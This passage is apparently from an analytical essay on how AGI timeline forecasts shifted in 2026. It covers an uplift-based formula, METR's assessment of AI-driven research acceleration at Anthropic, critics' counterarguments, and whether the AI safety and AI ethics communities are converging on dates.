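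The question changed again in August 2026, when AI Futures Project announced in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that its forecasts would now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Suppose someone gives AGI a 50% chance by 2029 on that assumption, but thinks there is a 20% chance that governments will delay it beyond then. Their overall estimate for AGI by 2029 is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. A forecaster who stops accounting for such delays will therefore give an earlier date, even without learning anything new about AI.

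### How much rests on the inputs

The August update shows how such a date comes about. Its simplest method estimates how much AI speeds up programmers, a multiple it calls uplift, and assumes that the excess over 1 doubles at a steady rate. The time left until a company would rather lose its programmers than its AI is

months left = *T* × log₂[(*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)]

where *u* is today's uplift, *U* is the uplift at which programmers become dispensable, and *T* is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's estimates were *u* = 2, *U* = 20 and *T* = 5. That gives 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, and so a date in spring 2028.

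His estimate of today's uplift is uncertain. Anthropic's staff put theirs at 4, but a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its result was too low, because people who found AI useful were less willing to join a study in which they might not be allowed to use it. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower limit. With an uplift of 1.04, the same formula would give spring 2030. The method also covers only programming, so getting from there to AGI requires a separate forecast.

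METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) then persuaded the team that AI was already speeding up AI research far more than it had expected. In August, even Kokotajlo, who had the team's most aggressive forecast, had put the chance of such a large acceleration by November below 4%. Lifland and colleagues said the METR report was their biggest single reason for now expecting a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Outsiders can't fully check the report because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

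Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the redacted evidence, drew a more dramatic conclusion from the public version in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). She starts from the finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Progress comes from more computing power and better methods, and AI researchers mostly improve the methods. If better methods used to supply half of the progress, they would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives these two equal weight, tripling the pace of discovery without more computing power requires 3² = 9 times as much work. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates about 4 to 9 times as much, then raises this to roughly 10 times because good ideas get harder to find. She notes that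 Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. If the speed-up compounds as AI improves, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) questions whether automating AI research would soon lead to AGI. METR's findings are about automating AI research, and people who expect AGI late often accept that this could happen soon. They doubt that AGI would quickly follow, because an AI that does brilliant AI research may still lack the data to become a good surgeon or negotiator, and collecting that data takes time outside the laboratory. Tadepalli also suspects that extra computing power for experiments explains some of the acceleration. He had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer, so this was a revision of his own view, and it went against the general movement that month. His objection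 seems right as far as it goes. The METR report is good evidence that AI research will be automated early, but it gives people who already thought something else was holding AGI back little reason to change their forecasts.

Other people close to the safety community also disagree about 2027. Mowshowitz gives a somewhat less than 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year, and thinks many people were belatedly reacting to things the companies had been saying for months. He also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose interviews had aired many of the doubts of 2025, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave about a 6% chance that Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 would come true.

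### Are the two communities converging?

The ethics side has no comparable record because its best-known writers gave no dates to revise. Most of what they wrote about AGI also predates capable agents. The position paper by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, AI Now's report, Bender and Hanna's book, and Kapoor and Narayanan's essays all came out in the first half of 2025. These works restated or sharpened criticisms of AGI after reasoning models had arrived, but they came too early to show what their authors think of the agents of 2026.

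New systems affect some of those criticisms much more than others. AI Now's remark about the shallowness of "today's" models described the models of 2025, so repeating it now requires new evidence. Gebru and Torres's objection that nobody can properly test a system with no defined purpose applies however capable the system is. If anything, it is more pressing for an agent that works unsupervised for hours.

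The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus came closer to making a testable prediction. According to Todd, Marcus called Eric Schmidt's July 2025 forecast of rapid progress in mathematics "pure fantasy". The progress came, so Marcus was wrong. But he is a critic of current methods rather than a representative of the ethics community, and his mistake about mathematics does not show that he changed his mind about AGI.

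So there is no evidence that the communities are converging on when AGI will arrive. Safety forecasters' views have probably moved further from those of experts in general during 2026, since some forecasters now see about an even chance of AGI before 2028. This comparison is imperfect, because LEAP's published AGI dates are from the spring, before the METR report. The communities could come to agree on policy while still disagreeing about dates. In the November 2026 survey, more than half of researchers wanted to slow or stop frontier AI, which Sandle presents as a sign that unease has spread beyond safety campaigners. However, people can want a slowdown or a halt for quite different reasons.

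LEAP's published results can't settle the matter. Its policy experts include people from AI Now, but it pools their answers with those of people from organisations such as RAND and GovAI. The results by profession show little difference between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts. Of 408 pairwise comparisons, 32 were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 20. This is evidence against the idea that economists are the sceptics and industry staff the enthusiasts. But ethics and safety researchers could belong to any of the four professions, so the comparisons don't show what either group believes.

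The panel's median could stay the same while the two communities moved apart. For example, ten of the 339 experts might work on safety and ten on ethics, with a panel median of 2050. If the safety researchers moved their forecasts from 2040 to 2032 over a year, and the ethics researchers moved theirs from 2060 to 2070, the gap between them would grow from 20 years to 38. The median would still be 2050, because nobody's forecast had crossed that date. To detect this, LEAP would need to ask its members which kind of work they do, recruit enough people from each community, and publish each group's forecasts separately in every wave.
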